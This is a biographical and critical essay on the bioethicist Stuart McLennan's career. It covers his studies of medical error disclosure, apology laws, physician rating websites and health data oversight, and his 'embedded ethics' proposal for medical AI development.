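# Stuart McLennan, bioethicist at the Technical University of Munich: career and work

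## From philosophy at Otago to a Basel doctorate on medical errors, 2002–2014

Stuart McLennan is a New Zealand bioethicist and a senior research associate at the Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine of the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Researchers in AI ethics know him mainly as first author of a proposal to place ethicists in the teams that develop medical AI. His first decade of research dealt instead with resuscitation, flu vaccination and, above all, what doctors tell patients after a mistake.

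Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health care and the life sciences. According to the Technical University of Munich's staff profile, *PD Dr. Stuart McLennan*, McLennan works in empirical bioethics, which combines ethical, legal and policy analysis with data from surveys, interviews and documents. A survey can show how many hospitals have a rule about informing patients of errors, but whether patients have a right to that information is a moral question. The claim that a new law will make doctors more open, however, is a prediction that researchers can check. Much of McLennan's early work concerns predictions of this kind.

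### Otago: resuscitation and flu vaccination

McLennan's doctoral thesis, *Medical Error Communication* (2014), lists a Bachelor of Arts in philosophy (2004) and a Master of Bioethics and Health Law with distinction (2008), both from the University of Otago in Dunedin. Peter Skegg of the law faculty and Neil Pickering of the Bioethics Centre supervised his master's thesis on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

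Doctors normally need a patient's consent before they treat, but a patient in cardiac arrest cannot give it, and hospital staff generally attempt CPR unless someone has recorded a decision against it. For a person already dying of something else, the attempt may cause injury and bring little benefit. In 2011 McLennan, Skegg and two co-authors asked whether the use of CPR in New Zealand is always lawful, and in 2012 McLennan examined how hospitals' CPR policies relate to the patient's best interests. The two questions are connected because, if doctors justify treatment without consent by the patient's interests, a policy of attempting CPR on everyone needs a defence for the patients it does not help. A 2025 article by McLennan and two Munich colleagues treats "slow codes", resuscitation attempts that staff deliberately make half-heartedly, as a symptom of inappropriate CPR policies.

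The flu papers concern the conflict between a health worker's freedom to refuse a vaccine and the duty not to infect patients. McLennan first treated it as a matter of employment law, in a 2007 article on New Zealand's Health and Safety in Employment Act, and then as one of professional ethics, in "Healer, heal thyself" (2008). By 2010 he and a co-author were calling for a different approach to low vaccination rates among hospital staff. He later co-supervised a Basel medical student's interview-based thesis on what health workers think of enforced measures.

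The physician Leo Anthony Celi co-wrote both the 2007 and 2008 flu articles with McLennan. They also wrote together about the quality of dying in a New Zealand teaching hospital, long-stay intensive-care patients, and, in 2012 and 2014, death rates among elderly patients in intensive care. Celi also co-wrote some of McLennan's work on AI.

### Complaints in Auckland, research in Bochum

From 2008 to 2009 McLennan worked full time as a complaints assessor for New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, the official who investigates complaints that a provider has breached patients' legal Code of Rights. He traces his interest in medical errors to this job. Communication came up constantly in the complaints, either as a cause of the bad care or in how staff behaved towards the patient afterwards. He also noticed that complainants often wanted one clinician severely punished and did not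 see why anyone should bother with the system that clinician worked in.

In 2010 and 2011 he held two part-time research posts at the Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, one in social policy and the other in medical ethics. In the social policy post, he and Martin Werding studied whether people can take their health cover with them when they move abroad. He also designed and taught a course on patient rights and health care complaints. His German contacts led to a 2012 article on error disclosure, which means telling a patient openly about a medical error (many guidelines call it open disclosure). McLennan and his co-authors found that disclosure played no significant role in German health policy. German law already favoured disclosure in one respect, though, because since 2008 it has voided insurance clauses under which a doctor could lose cover by admitting liability.

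### The Basel studies

McLennan wrote his doctorate at the University of Basel's Institute for Biomedical Ethics between 2011 and 2014, under Bernice Elger, with the anaesthetist Daniel Scheidegger as second supervisor. According to the Technical University of Munich, it earned the highest grade, summa cum laude. The thesis consists of ten articles with an introduction and a discussion. McLennan starts from the disparity between attitudes to disclosing harmful errors and actual practice. Almost all patients want to be told about such errors, and clinicians agree in principle that they should be, but international studies suggested that as few as 30% are disclosed to patients.

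Nobody had published figures on Swiss hospitals, so in September and October 2011 McLennan and colleagues wrote to 379 of them. They asked whether the hospital had an internal standard under which staff promptly tell patients or relatives about errors that cause harm. Of the 205 that replied (54%), 46% had a standard, 16% planned to introduce one within twelve months, and 38% had neither a standard nor plans for one. That last group included 53% of psychiatric, rehabilitation and specialty clinics, compared with 25% of university and acute-care hospitals.

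McLennan and his co-authors called this a promising state of affairs, which seems too generous. The hospitals reported on themselves, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true share with a standard may well be below 46%. The team did not see what the standards contained. Having a written standard also doesn't guarantee disclosure. In a 2005 American study, 85% of hospitals had a written disclosure policy, but a year later American risk managers estimated that a quarter of serious errors still went undisclosed. A 2010 German survey had found a standard in only 22% of hospitals, but it asked about standards that also included offering the patient support, so the comparison makes Switzerland look better than it should.

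The second survey went to all 542 clinically active anaesthesiologists in Switzerland's five university hospitals between July 2012 and April 2013. Of these, 281 (52%) replied. All agreed that patients should be told about serious errors, meaning errors that cause permanent injury or potentially life-threatening harm. Agreement fell to 77% for minor errors and 19% for near misses, where an error could have caused harm but did not. Only 12% had received any training in disclosing errors, and 93% were interested in getting some.

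The same questionnaire covered how errors affect doctors. About half (51%) reported anxiety about future errors, 36% reported worse sleep, and 90% disagreed that hospitals give them adequate support. Almost all respondents (97%) thought doctors should report serious errors within the hospital, but only 59% thought they should report near misses, from which a hospital can learn without anyone having been hurt. Doctors who believed that their hospital made changes after a report had about twice the odds of strongly supporting the reporting of serious errors.

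The survey's implications about the law are harder to judge. Most respondents (59%) thought it at least somewhat likely that they would face a malpractice complaint within a year, but their views on malpractice did not predict how willing they were to disclose or report serious errors. In fact, 71% thought that telling a patient about a serious error would make a lawsuit less likely. Attitudes differed strongly between the five departments, although all belonged to one specialty in one small country. McLennan takes this as a sign that local culture matters more than the law, which goes a little further than the design allows. All five departments worked under the same national criminal law, so the survey could not measure the effect of a different law. It also recorded attitudes without checking what the doctors actually told patients. He had meant to survey surgeons as well, to compare specialties,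 but the first surgical department hardly took part and the others showed little interest. Better evidence on the law comes from an older study he cites, in which Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 American and Canadian physicians and found similar attitudes under very different malpractice regimes.

Two interview studies explored why errors go undisclosed. In 2012, Martin Diebold, a medical student whose thesis McLennan co-supervised, interviewed 18 nurses in two German-speaking cantons. The nurses generally thought patients should be told about every error, but many said most errors are not disclosed. Some who had told a patient about an error were surprised that the patient trusted them more afterwards. The nurses cited personal character and a lack of hospital guidance as obstacles more often than legal trouble. None reported having made a serious error, so the study offers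 little evidence about the cases where disclosure is hardest.

McLennan himself interviewed 23 stakeholders between October 2012 and February 2013, including law professors, a hospital lawyer, heads of quality, senior doctors and representatives of a liability insurer. Legal concerns were much more prominent in these interviews. McLennan, Shaw and colleagues (2015), in *Professional liability insurance and medical error disclosure*, reported that worries about insurance often inhibited communication after an error, and that providers particularly feared losing their cover if they apologised. Some hospitals were moving towards insuring themselves, which leaves them freer to talk. But the detailed accounts came from a minority of interviewees with a legal or quality background, and most of the clinicians had never experienced interference from an insurer. The lawyers may have seen a problem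 the doctors missed, or they may have seen only the cases that had already gone wrong.

### Would apology laws help?

An apology law stops a court from treating an apology as proof of fault. By 2014 such laws existed in 36 American states, all of Australia and most of Canada. Most of the American and Australian laws protect only expressions of sympathy. The Canadian laws, which follow British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006, also protect admissions of fault and preserve the speaker's insurance cover. Some legal scholars wanted stronger protection in Australia, arguing that the existing laws did little to calm doctors' fears.

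McLennan and Robert Truog, a medical ethicist at Harvard, replied in 2013 that the whole strategy was mistaken, and with Leigh Rich they extended the case to Canada. They argued that an apology does not establish negligence. The court asks whether the doctor met the standard of a prudent colleague, decides largely on expert evidence, and treats the doctor's admission as one more opinion. The laws therefore protect doctors from a risk that hardly exists. They also argued that doctors keep quiet because of shame, a habit of blame among colleagues, and not knowing how to hold the conversation, none of which legislation addresses. Hospitals would therefore do more good by training and supporting their staff. McLennan was drawn to a model from the Harvard hospitals, where a few trained coaches are on call day and night to help clinicians prepare for these conversations.

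McLennan's best example is New Zealand, where a no-fault compensation scheme has removed virtually all risk of litigation since the 1970s, yet providers are still afraid to talk about errors. Well-known disclosure programmes in Michigan and Kentucky succeeded without any change in the law. These cases are decent evidence that legal reform is neither enough nor always needed, but they don't show that apology laws achieve nothing. The oldest American apology laws date from 1986, but McLennan acknowledges that hardly anybody had collected the data to evaluate them. For Canada, he relied on a newspaper report that lawyers remained reluctant to recommend apologies.

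Two advocates of the laws objected that even if doctors' fear is unfounded, a law may ease it. McLennan answered that governments should not legislate to correct a misunderstanding of the law. That is a view about the purpose of legislation, and it leaves open whether the laws work. The thesis cited no controlled trial of training either. An Australian evaluation attributed more frequent disclosure to hospital policies and specially trained staff, while a British national policy that came with workshops spread slowly. McLennan does not oppose every legal protection, and he and his colleagues recommend considering a law that would stop insurers from withdrawing cover over an apology.

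### Apologies on order

McLennan later argued about a case that his former employer, the Health and Disability Commissioner, decided in 2013. The Commissioner found that a midwife had failed to discuss vitamin K with the parents before a birth and had carried out a newborn screening test late. The baby later needed an urgent operation for bleeding inside the skull. The Commissioner recommended a written apology to the parents and a separate one to the baby, for her to read when she was old enough. Providers are not formally required to follow such recommendations, but the Commissioner publicly names those who refuse, and 98% comply. Of the 41 investigations published that year, 38 appear to have included a recommendation to apologise.

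McLennan, Simon Walker and Leigh Rich objected that an apology gets its value from the speaker's own recognition of having done wrong. An apology made under threat is a self-interested performance that gives the patient no real acknowledgement, and a regulator that demands one treats an adult professional as a moral minor. Parents may reasonably make a child apologise, because the child may grow into meaning it, but a regulator has no such relationship with a midwife. They proposed that the Commissioner teach providers why apologies matter and let them decide whether to apologise. They conceded that some patients who deserve an apology would then get none.

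That concession is a large one, because the harmed patients bear the consequences. The paper offers no data on how New Zealand complainants felt about the apologies they received, and according to the Commissioner's own policy, complainants do not regard an apology as minor. It does cite the legal scholar Jeffrey Helmreich, who holds that apologies without self-criticism seem to help victims less than no apology at all. A forced apology is often insincere, but it may still be worth something to the person who receives it, since some patients may want the fault acknowledged in writing even by someone who resents doing it.

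### When should a medical error be a crime?

Articles 117 and 125 of the Swiss Penal Code allow doctors to be prosecuted for ordinary negligence that causes death or bodily injury. English criminal law generally applies only when much more serious negligence causes death. In January 2014, McLennan and Elger argued that Switzerland's threshold was too low and that the criminal law should be kept for wilful or reckless conduct. They reasoned that punishment cannot deter errors because nobody intends them. Most errors also have several causes, such as fatigue, understaffing or a badly designed procedure, so they considered it misleading to blame the last person involved. They added that clinicians under investigation become defensive just when the hospital needs to find out what happened.

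The interviews partly supported this. Informants agreed that prosecutions were rare, and one called the fear of them misplaced. Others considered that fear a major obstacle to openness and described investigations that ended without a conviction but did lasting damage to the people involved. A few lawyers reportedly filed criminal complaints just to obtain free evidence for a civil claim.

Several informants also asked why doctors should be exempt when a driver who injures someone through negligence faces prosecution, an objection that McLennan and Elger never quite answer. If the reasoning about deterrence is sound, it seems to apply to the driver as well, and the proposal becomes a reform of criminal negligence in general. The deterrence argument also fits some errors better than others. No threat will prevent a momentary slip, but a threat might persuade someone to do a tedious check that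 they would otherwise skip.

In the thesis, McLennan also draws support from Ron Paterson, a former Health and Disability Commissioner and a co-author of the 2011 article on CPR. Paterson at first resisted New Zealand's narrowing of the criminal law in the 1990s, but after ten years in office he came to think that even manslaughter convictions were unhelpful. He pointed out that patients kept dying from wrongly administered vincristine, a cancer drug, after well-publicised prosecutions in England. McLennan accepts that Switzerland is unlikely to repeal its offences. As a fallback, he suggests some form of corporate criminal liability, so that courts would at least look at the hospital as well as the individual.

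McLennan concludes in the final chapter of the thesis that the law gets far too much attention, which is a little surprising because six of the ten articles deal with law or regulation. He made the point again in a separate 2018 article, *The law as a barrier to error disclosure*, where he grants that researchers consistently identify legal fears as one of the most important barriers but calls the focus on them misguided. He would put the effort into the culture of individual hospitals and departments, and into training and supporting clinicians. This view agrees with his survey of anaesthesiologists better than with his interviews, and it fits awkwardly with the article on criminal law, where fear of prosecution was a reason for reform. The two positions are compatible, because it may be unjust to prosecute a doctor for a slip even if ending such prosecutions would not change what patients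 are told. But in that case the argument for reform has to rest mainly on fairness to clinicians, and much less on better communication.

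## Hannover, Basel and the move to Munich: doctor ratings and patient data, 2014–2022

After his doctorate, McLennan worked with the medical ethicist Daniel Strech at Hannover Medical School and kept an affiliation with the Basel institute where he had written his thesis. Only the affiliations printed in his articles indicate the dates. *Developments in the Frequency of Ratings and Evaluation Tendencies* (August 2017), written with Strech and Reimann, lists Hannover first and Basel second. *Public Awareness and Use of German Physician Ratings Websites* (November 2017), written with Strech and colleagues, lists Basel first. *The ethical oversight of health care improvement activities in Switzerland*, a conference abstract from March 2019, lists only Basel, but *Quantitative Ratings and Narrative Comments on Swiss Physician Rating Websites* (July 2019) lists the Technical University of Munich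 ahead of Basel. He therefore probably moved to Munich in the first half of 2019, though publication delays make this date approximate.

Much of his research in this period deals with information from patients, either in their online reviews of doctors or in treatment records held in hospital databases. The recurring problem is who decides what happens to this information.

### Who rates doctors?

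Physician rating websites let patients score and comment on doctors anonymously. In theory, this helps other patients find good doctors and shows doctors what to improve. But German doctors' representatives expected abuse, and in 2009 the president of the German Medical Association called the sites "platforms for denunciation".

That fear proved unfounded. In late 2014, McLennan and colleagues repeated a 2010 count by Strech and Reimann with a different sample, looking up 298 randomly chosen doctors in Hamburg and Thuringia on seven German rating sites. Patients had rated 96% of the doctors on at least one site, up from 65% in 2010. The average rating was 1.1, on a scale where 1 is positive, 2 neutral and 3 negative.

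The team calculated that doctors gained only four new ratings each per year. They seem to have added up the sites' averages, although each average covers only the doctors rated on that site. Weighting the averages by the number of rated doctors gives about 16 ratings per sampled doctor in 2014 and two in 2010. That is closer to three new ratings a year, but from a much lower starting point.

In 2016 the group mailed a questionnaire to 1,600 randomly chosen residents of Nordhorn, Hildesheim, Bremen and Hamburg to find out who writes the ratings. They received 280 replies, a response rate of 18% after excluding 58 people who had moved, died or could not take part. McLennan and colleagues reported that 72.5% of respondents knew of rating sites for doctors, 44% of those had used one, and 23% of the users had rated a doctor (19 people, about 7% of all respondents). Younger people used the sites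 more. When looking for a new doctor, 94% valued the advice of family, friends and colleagues, while 32% valued rating sites. The sites mattered more to people who had moved house three or more times in ten years, perhaps because newcomers have fewer people to ask.

With so few replies, these figures can't represent the four cities. They probably overstate awareness, since people who refused to take part commonly said they weren't interested in the subject. Earlier German surveys found awareness of about 30% in 2012 and 2013, but they used online panels, so the size of the increase is also uncertain. The finding that few people rate doctors is more reliable, because those interested enough to answer the survey were presumably also more likely to have rated one.

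McLennan, Strech and Kahrass (2018) followed this up in *Why are so few patients rating their physicians*, using 50 written explanations from survey respondents and 22 short telephone interviews. People said they would rate a doctor only after a very good or very bad experience. Some found a visit to the doctor too intimate to discuss in public or doubted they could judge medical work. Others feared consequences for themselves or the doctor, and a few worried that praise would make it even harder to get an appointment with a good doctor.

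If angry patients are as ready to write reviews as delighted ones, the sites should contain many bad reviews. The team suggests that there are few because fear makes patients censor themselves. That fits the interviews, but fear can't be the whole explanation, because McLennan's Swiss studies found that some sites also keep criticism out.

### What Swiss rating sites leave out

Between November 2017 and July 2018, McLennan searched for 966 randomly selected doctors from the Zurich and Geneva regions on three Swiss rating sites and on Google. As far as he knew, no earlier study of doctor ratings had included Google. According to the abstract on the Basel institute's website, patients had rated half of the doctors he could find on Google, but only 4.5% of those he could find on DocApp, one of the Swiss sites.

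McLennan (2019), in *The Content and Nature of Narrative Comments on Swiss Physician Rating Websites*, then classified all 849 comments about these doctors. Of these, 83% were positive and 14.5% negative. Google had 111 of the 123 negative comments, about a fifth of all comments there. Medicosearch had ten negative comments out of 234, DocApp two out of 57, and OkDoc none out of 38. Nearly half of the specific complaints were about how doctors and staff dealt with people, something patients are well placed to judge. All but one of the 43 comments about costs or bills were on Google.

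The sites' rules explain much of this difference. OkDoc deletes every negative comment, a policy it adopted after a federal data commissioner decided it had to remove certain ones. Medicosearch informs the doctor before it publishes criticism. If the doctor objects, the site switches off that doctor's feedback function, which also removes the praise.

Medicosearch also agreed to give McLennan the reviews it had refused to publish between September 2008 and September 2017. McLennan (2020) reported in *Rejected Online Feedback From a Swiss Physician Rating Website* that 56% of these 2,352 reviews were negative and a quarter were positive. Only 4.3% of the comments the site had published about the sampled doctors were negative. Some rejections have an innocent explanation, since 279 reviews lacked the required written comment and another 170 were incomprehensible, test entries or otherwise not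 genuine feedback. But only eight comments were abusive, so abusive language can't explain why the rejected reviews were so much more negative than the published ones.

McLennan suspects a conflict of interest, because Medicosearch now depends on doctors who pay for its appointment-booking system. This is plausible but hard to establish. The company gave no reasons for the rejections and never told him how many reviews it had received, so nobody can calculate what share of the negative reviews it rejected. He says only that the shift to paid bookings happened in "recent years", but more than three quarters of the rejected reviews date from 2009 to 2014. He also classified the reviews himself, without a second coder. When he asked for newer material in 2019, the company replied that it had deleted all its rejected reviews because of new data-protection rules.

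The evidence that readers see an unduly flattering selection of reviews is much stronger than the evidence about motive. Few patients write reviews, some unhappy patients keep quiet, and some critical reviews never appear. McLennan proposes common, published criteria for all Swiss sites. These would help with the reviews that never appear, but patients who fear their doctor's reaction need some other reassurance.

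### Care that is also research

Hospitals hold far more information about patients than any rating site. A learning health system routinely uses data from patient care to produce knowledge and improve that care. *Towards a Responsible Transition to Learning Healthcare Systems in Precision Medicine* describes methods ranging from analysing existing records to running randomised trials within everyday treatment.

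Conventional rules treat care and research as separate activities. Care should serve the individual patient, while research seeks general knowledge and normally needs approval from an ethics committee and the participants' informed consent. In a learning health system, one project may be both. For example, a hospital that compares infection rates after two routine ways of closing a wound wants to help its own patients, but other hospitals can also use the result.

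For *The spectrum of ethical issues in a Learning Health Care System* (2018), McLennan, Kahrass and colleagues searched for publications from 2007 to 2015, found 1,258 and analysed 65. They identified 67 distinct ethical issues in these and sorted them by the phase of the learning process in which they arise. The conflict between existing regulation and learning health care was a recurring theme. The number of issues shows how wide the debate is, but not how often each problem occurs in practice or how much it matters.

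Switzerland's National Association for Quality Development in Hospitals and Clinics (ANQ) requires hospitals to record outcomes such as falls, wound infections and repeat operations. In *The inconsistent ethical oversight of healthcare quality data in Switzerland*, McLennan, Maritz and colleagues (2018) compared the use of these data for quality control and for research. For quality control, hospitals seek neither ethics approval nor patients' consent. Researchers who want the same patient-level data need approval from an ethics committee. Patients must also have been notified and given a chance to refuse, unless the committee grants an exception.

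ANQ justified its practice by saying that the law requires the data, that its work is not research, and that it never sees the key linking the data to named patients. McLennan and his co-authors accept that insurance law probably allows the collection without consent. They reject the argument about the key because the hospitals still hold it, which makes the data coded, not anonymous. Outside researchers don't see the key either. Since ANQ and outside researchers both use scientific methods and publish their results, McLennan and his co-authors argue that oversight should depend on the risk to patients, not on whether someone calls the activity research.

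Their criticism of the label is convincing, but they only sketch an alternative. They warn that research ethics committees will not always be the right body to assess the risk, but do not say who should. They also do not discuss a possible reason for treating the two uses differently. ANQ follows a set measurement plan that all hospitals have signed up to, while outside researchers choose their own questions, which patients might reasonably want someone to check.

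To see how the rules work in practice, McLennan interviewed 38 people between July 2017 and February 2018. Half ran projects to improve care, and the others included clinical ethicists, heads of quality and members of ethics committees. He found widespread uncertainty about which projects needed review. Many investigators sent ethics committees projects they knew the law didn't cover, to avoid trouble when publishing. The interviews are good evidence of confusion among professionals, but they can't show how much oversight patients want because none of the groups represented patients.

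According to the Swiss Personalized Health Network (SPHN, 2025), using routine hospital data for quality assurance in Switzerland now usually requires approval under the hospital's own data rules, often even if the data are anonymised. This brings the two kinds of use closer together by adding a requirement for quality work. It is only part of what McLennan and his colleagues wanted, since they were also worried about overregulation.

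In *The challenge of local consent requirements for global critical care databases* (2019), McLennan, Shaw and Celi considered databases of intensive-care records, which several countries have built and which can support research, teaching and better care. Combining records from different countries makes consent harder to handle because national rules differ. Under the Swiss rules, for example, a hospital would normally have to inform patients before researchers could reuse their coded data. Many intensive-care patients are also too ill to consent. If hospitals in countries with strict rules do not contribute, a global database will mostly contain records of patients from other countries.

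McLennan's later research on medical AI raises similar questions, because developers often train such systems on records from patient care. The Technical University of Munich lists data science and AI as part of his work on learning health systems, and in 2022 he published a book chapter on the ethical oversight of data science in health care. His Swiss studies may also have contributed to embedded ethics, the 2020 proposal to place ethicists in development teams. They had shown that a single ethics review suits some projects badly, and an ethicist who stays with the project is one possible answer. This link is more speculative because it is inferred from the order of the work, and his new colleagues in Munich may have contributed just as much.

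### The Munich institute and the pandemic

Alena Buyx, a physician with further degrees in philosophy and sociology, directs the Munich institute. According to *Prof. Dr. med. Alena M. Buyx*, a profile from the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, she worked in Kiel, Münster, Harvard and London before her appointment, and chaired the German Ethics Council from 2020. She works with clinicians, lawyers and social scientists, among others. McLennan had written the Swiss studies of doctor ratings alone, but in keeping with this approach, most of his articles from Munich have several authors.

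Amelia Fiske became one of his most frequent co-authors there. She contributed to the embedded ethics proposal and was first author of several of the group's COVID-19 studies, including ones on patients' health during the pandemic, trust in vaccines and structural inequality in Europe. The group also studied why people in Germany and Switzerland followed public health rules, and the limits of their solidarity. McLennan was usually one of several contributors to this research. He and Fiske also wrote together about diversity in German-speaking medical ethics.

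The pandemic study closest to McLennan's earlier work, and the only one on the university's list with him as first author, appeared in June 2022. He, Fiske, Buyx and three co-authors interviewed stakeholders in Bavaria about the secondary use of health data, meaning research on data that hospitals or doctors originally collected for treatment. They asked about practices as well as attitudes, which matters because the Swiss interviews had shown that investigators may follow stricter procedures than the law requires. A pandemic is also a severe test of consent rules, since researchers need results quickly and the patients' data has already been collected. As in Switzerland, interviews can show how people understand and apply the rules, but they can't measure how many research projects the rules prevent.

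He kept his ties to Basel and published several studies with Matthias Briel on how clinical trials work and fail. In one from 2022, they attribute a lack of transparency about abandoned trials to the investigators' sense of failure, which resembles the shame that McLennan had described among doctors after medical errors.

In December 2020, Basel's medical faculty also awarded him the habilitation in biomedical ethics. In German-speaking countries, this postdoctoral qualification entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently at a university. It allows McLennan to use the title Privatdozent (PD). Around 2021, the Institute for Biomedical Ethics in Basel still described him as a lecturer there.

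Because he worked in Munich, he then had the qualification transferred to the medical faculty there, completing the transfer in autumn 2021. The German version of his Technical University of Munich profile correctly calls this an *Umhabilitation*, a routine transfer between faculties, but the English version mistranslates it as "rehabilitation".

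## Embedded ethics: the proposal and its use, 2020–2024

On 31 July 2020, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published "An embedded ethics approach for AI development", with McLennan as first author. In embedded ethics, ethicists work with the developers of a technology from planning through use. An older meaning of the term is ethics teaching within computer science courses.

Buyx gave an example in a TUM interview about the proposal, *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development*. Roboticists at the university were planning model flats in which older people would live with robot assistants. An open layout with few doors would give the robots room to move, but older people are used to private rooms and might find such a flat upsetting. The engineers had not explicitly considered this until a joint meeting with the ethicists. Buyx did not say whether the engineers changed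 the plans.

### Three articles from 2020

Two of McLennan's co-authors brought expertise that the Munich ethicists lacked. Sami Haddadin, a roboticist, directed the Munich School of Robotics and Machine Intelligence, which ran the project with the model flats. Ruth Müller, a professor of science and technology policy, works in science and technology studies, which examines how researchers work and how society and technology shape each other. She had helped develop a way of interviewing scientists as colleagues, which the team later used to interview its own engineers.

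That autumn, the ethicist Daniel Tigard, who had written on the concept of responsibility, joined Fiske and colleagues on the article *Embedded Ethics Could Help Implement the Pipeline Model Framework*. It responded to a framework by Char and two co-authors for machine learning in health care, which raises ethical questions at each stage of a product's development, from conception to implementation. Char and his co-authors admitted that the framework was incomplete, that it left open who should do the work, and that finding an ethical problem does not settle how to weigh the competing values.

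Fiske and her co-authors, including McLennan, answered that an ethicist on the team would notice problems missing from any list, and that developers and ethicists should do the work together. They described embedded ethics as a way to move from identifying a problem to acting on it, but did not explain how an ethicist should weigh competing values, such as a more accurate diagnosis against a loss of privacy. Critics later returned to this omission.

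McLennan was also first author of a more sceptical commentary in the same issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, written with Fiske, Celi and Meredith Lee of the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Ethics Is Not a Panacea* (2020) discussed a commercial algorithm that affected millions of patients. Its designers had left out race to avoid bias, but they used the cost of past care as a measure of patients' need for care. Black patients incur about $1,800 less a year in medical costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm badly underestimated their needs.

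The four authors doubted that a different measure, such as the probability of death, would have made the algorithm fair. Death rates from critical illness are higher in American hospitals that serve mostly minority patients, even after researchers adjust for how ill the patients were. An algorithm can therefore predict deaths accurately in every group and still reproduce an injustice. The authors concluded that frameworks "are never enough" and called for more diverse development teams and for design work with the communities that technology has harmed.

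This limits what embedded ethics can do. An ethicist at the planning stage might well have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, but no member of a development team can remove the inequality that made the data misleading.

### The 2022 argument

*Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022) sets out the full proposal. McLennan and Buyx had the initial idea for the paper, and McLennan wrote the first draft with help from Fiske and Tigard. McLennan and colleagues also declared that Haddadin, one of the paper's six authors, had founded the robotics company Franka Emika. Haddadin therefore had both commercial experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

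McLennan and his co-authors start from the large number of ethical principles published for AI. A 2019 review had found 84 documents containing such principles, many of them close to the traditional principles of medical ethics, such as doing good and avoiding harm. But the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt had argued that principles work less well for AI developers than for doctors, because developers have no shared aim comparable to the patient's good, no long professional tradition, no proven methods for putting principles into practice, and no strong system of accountability. Without binding rules, developers interpret the principles as they see fit. Laws would help, but McLennan and his co-authors expect difficult questions to remain, as they do in hospitals, where doctors have plenty of rules and still consult ethicists.

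Universities have added ethics to technical degrees, which the authors welcome. They argue, however, that most developers will still not learn enough ethics to manage alone, because applying principles to real cases takes intensive study and few people will become experts in both fields.

Ethics committees often see a medical AI system only when it reaches a clinical trial. By then the developers have chosen the data, the purpose and much of the design, and these are hard to change. McLennan and his co-authors conclude that ethical analysis has to begin well before clinical testing.

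The argument about timing is the strongest part of the proposal. The argument about courses proves less than it seems to, because a developer with modest training might know enough to call an ethicist when a problem comes up. McLennan and his colleagues reject that arrangement because a team that calls for help only when it notices a problem will miss others. The example of the open-plan flats supports them, because the engineers could hardly have asked for advice about a difficulty they hadn't noticed.

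The answer McLennan and his colleagues give to Mittelstadt is only partly convincing. They say the weakness of principles matters less in medical AI, because medicine has common goals and a history that ethicists can bring into the team. That may supply the missing aims and traditions, but it doesn't give a software company a doctor's duty to the patient or make the company accountable to anyone.

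### Nine points of guidance

By an "ethical issue", McLennan and colleagues mean any uncertainty or disagreement about what to do, or about how to understand an ethical concept, in relation to a medical AI technology. Examples include who will benefit from a device, whether the training data are biased, and whether a robot will replace human workers. Their guidance for dealing with such issues comes to nine points:

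1. Ethicists anticipate, identify and address ethical issues during development.
2. They do this together with the developers, as a continuing process.
3. Ethicists and technical staff exchange views regularly, formally or informally.
4. Ethicists make clear which ethical theories they are using.
5. They explain why those theories, and the positions they reach, suit the goals of the project.
6. The team establishes at the start who makes decisions.
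7. The team looks for ways to make its ethical analysis public without breaching confidentiality or intellectual property.
8. Ethicists need skill in ethical analysis and applied work, plus a basic understanding of the technology and the clinical field.
9. Projects give people opportunities to acquire this knowledge, both beforehand and along the way.

Ideally, the ethicist is a dedicated member of the team. The authors cite Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years in this role at Harvard's Wyss Institute for Biologically Inspired Engineering, where she attended laboratory meetings, co-authored papers and helped draft research protocols. Her case shows that scientists and an ethicist can work together for a long time, but it comes from genomics and is little evidence about commercial AI. If a project can't afford such a post, an ethicist from elsewhere can join its meetings in person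 or online, as long as they attend regularly from the start.

McLennan and his co-authors don't settle who decides when an ethicist and a developer disagree. The lead developer could keep the final say, much as a doctor does after consulting a clinical ethicist, and could then reject the ethicist's advice even when it is right. Alternatively, the team could share decisions more equally. McLennan and his co-authors ask each team to agree on a procedure for disagreements but don't propose one.

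### How it differs from RRI

Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) is an earlier framework for steering new technology through anticipation, reflection, public inclusion and responsiveness. McLennan and his co-authors share its aim of considering a technology's effects early and with many groups of people, but they see governance as RRI's central concern. They argue that embedded ethicists should not try to govern development, because developers will talk openly only if the ethicist is a collaborator.

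They also object that a popular definition of RRI mentions marketable products. An ethicist should be free to doubt that technology is the best answer to a social need, which may be hard for someone who is also helping to make a product acceptable to buyers.

In practice the two approaches are closer than this suggests. The authors expect companies to pay for embedded ethicists once they see the value to "the bottom line". In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (2025), written for Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI, Tigard goes further and presents embedded ethics as a competitive advantage that makes products more likely to be adopted. He recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you". This approach may be necessary to persuade companies to take on ethicists, but it weakens the claim that embedded ethics stays separate from marketing.

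### Objections and replies

McLennan and his co-authors acknowledge that an ethicist in a company may have far less power than the people who finance the product, and they cite the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. They also note that a company could keep an ethicist mainly for appearances, a practice known as ethics washing. Asked how to prevent this, Buyx told TUM that nobody could be certain of avoiding it, and that AI would ultimately need laws, codes of conduct and possibly state incentives as well. The 2022 paper likewise suggests regulation or certification. These replies imply that the approach works best where something else already holds the company to account.

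Confidentiality creates a different problem, because outsiders need to see an ethicist's work to judge it, but companies protect their designs. The proposed compromise is a public report on the reasoning that lists the main issues, the theory used, the disagreements and whatever remains unresolved. A company could presumably still withhold the most embarrassing parts as trade secrets.

The most thorough outside criticism came from Bleher and Braun (2023) at the University of Bonn. Their paper, *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, compared embedded ethics with two other approaches. Ethically aligned approaches use tools such as checklists to apply agreed principles, while value sensitive design identifies the values of the people affected and turns them into design requirements. Bleher and Braun found embedded ethics the most closely attuned to its setting, and therefore at risk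 of being biased by it. They argued that it has no criteria for a good ethical judgement, so its judgements depend on the individual ethicist. Two ethicists could judge similar cases differently, and an ethicist could manipulate the team or go unheard.

McLennan and his co-authors can reply that points 4 and 5 of their guidance require ethicists to state and justify their theories. Doing so would expose a careless or partisan judgement, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between two careful ethicists who hold different theories. Principles don't settle such disputes either, and Bleher and Braun themselves complain that principle-based approaches can't rank competing principles. Their criticism about quality control is more damaging. They point out that the 2020 proposal left open how to tell whether embedded ethicists "have done a good job".

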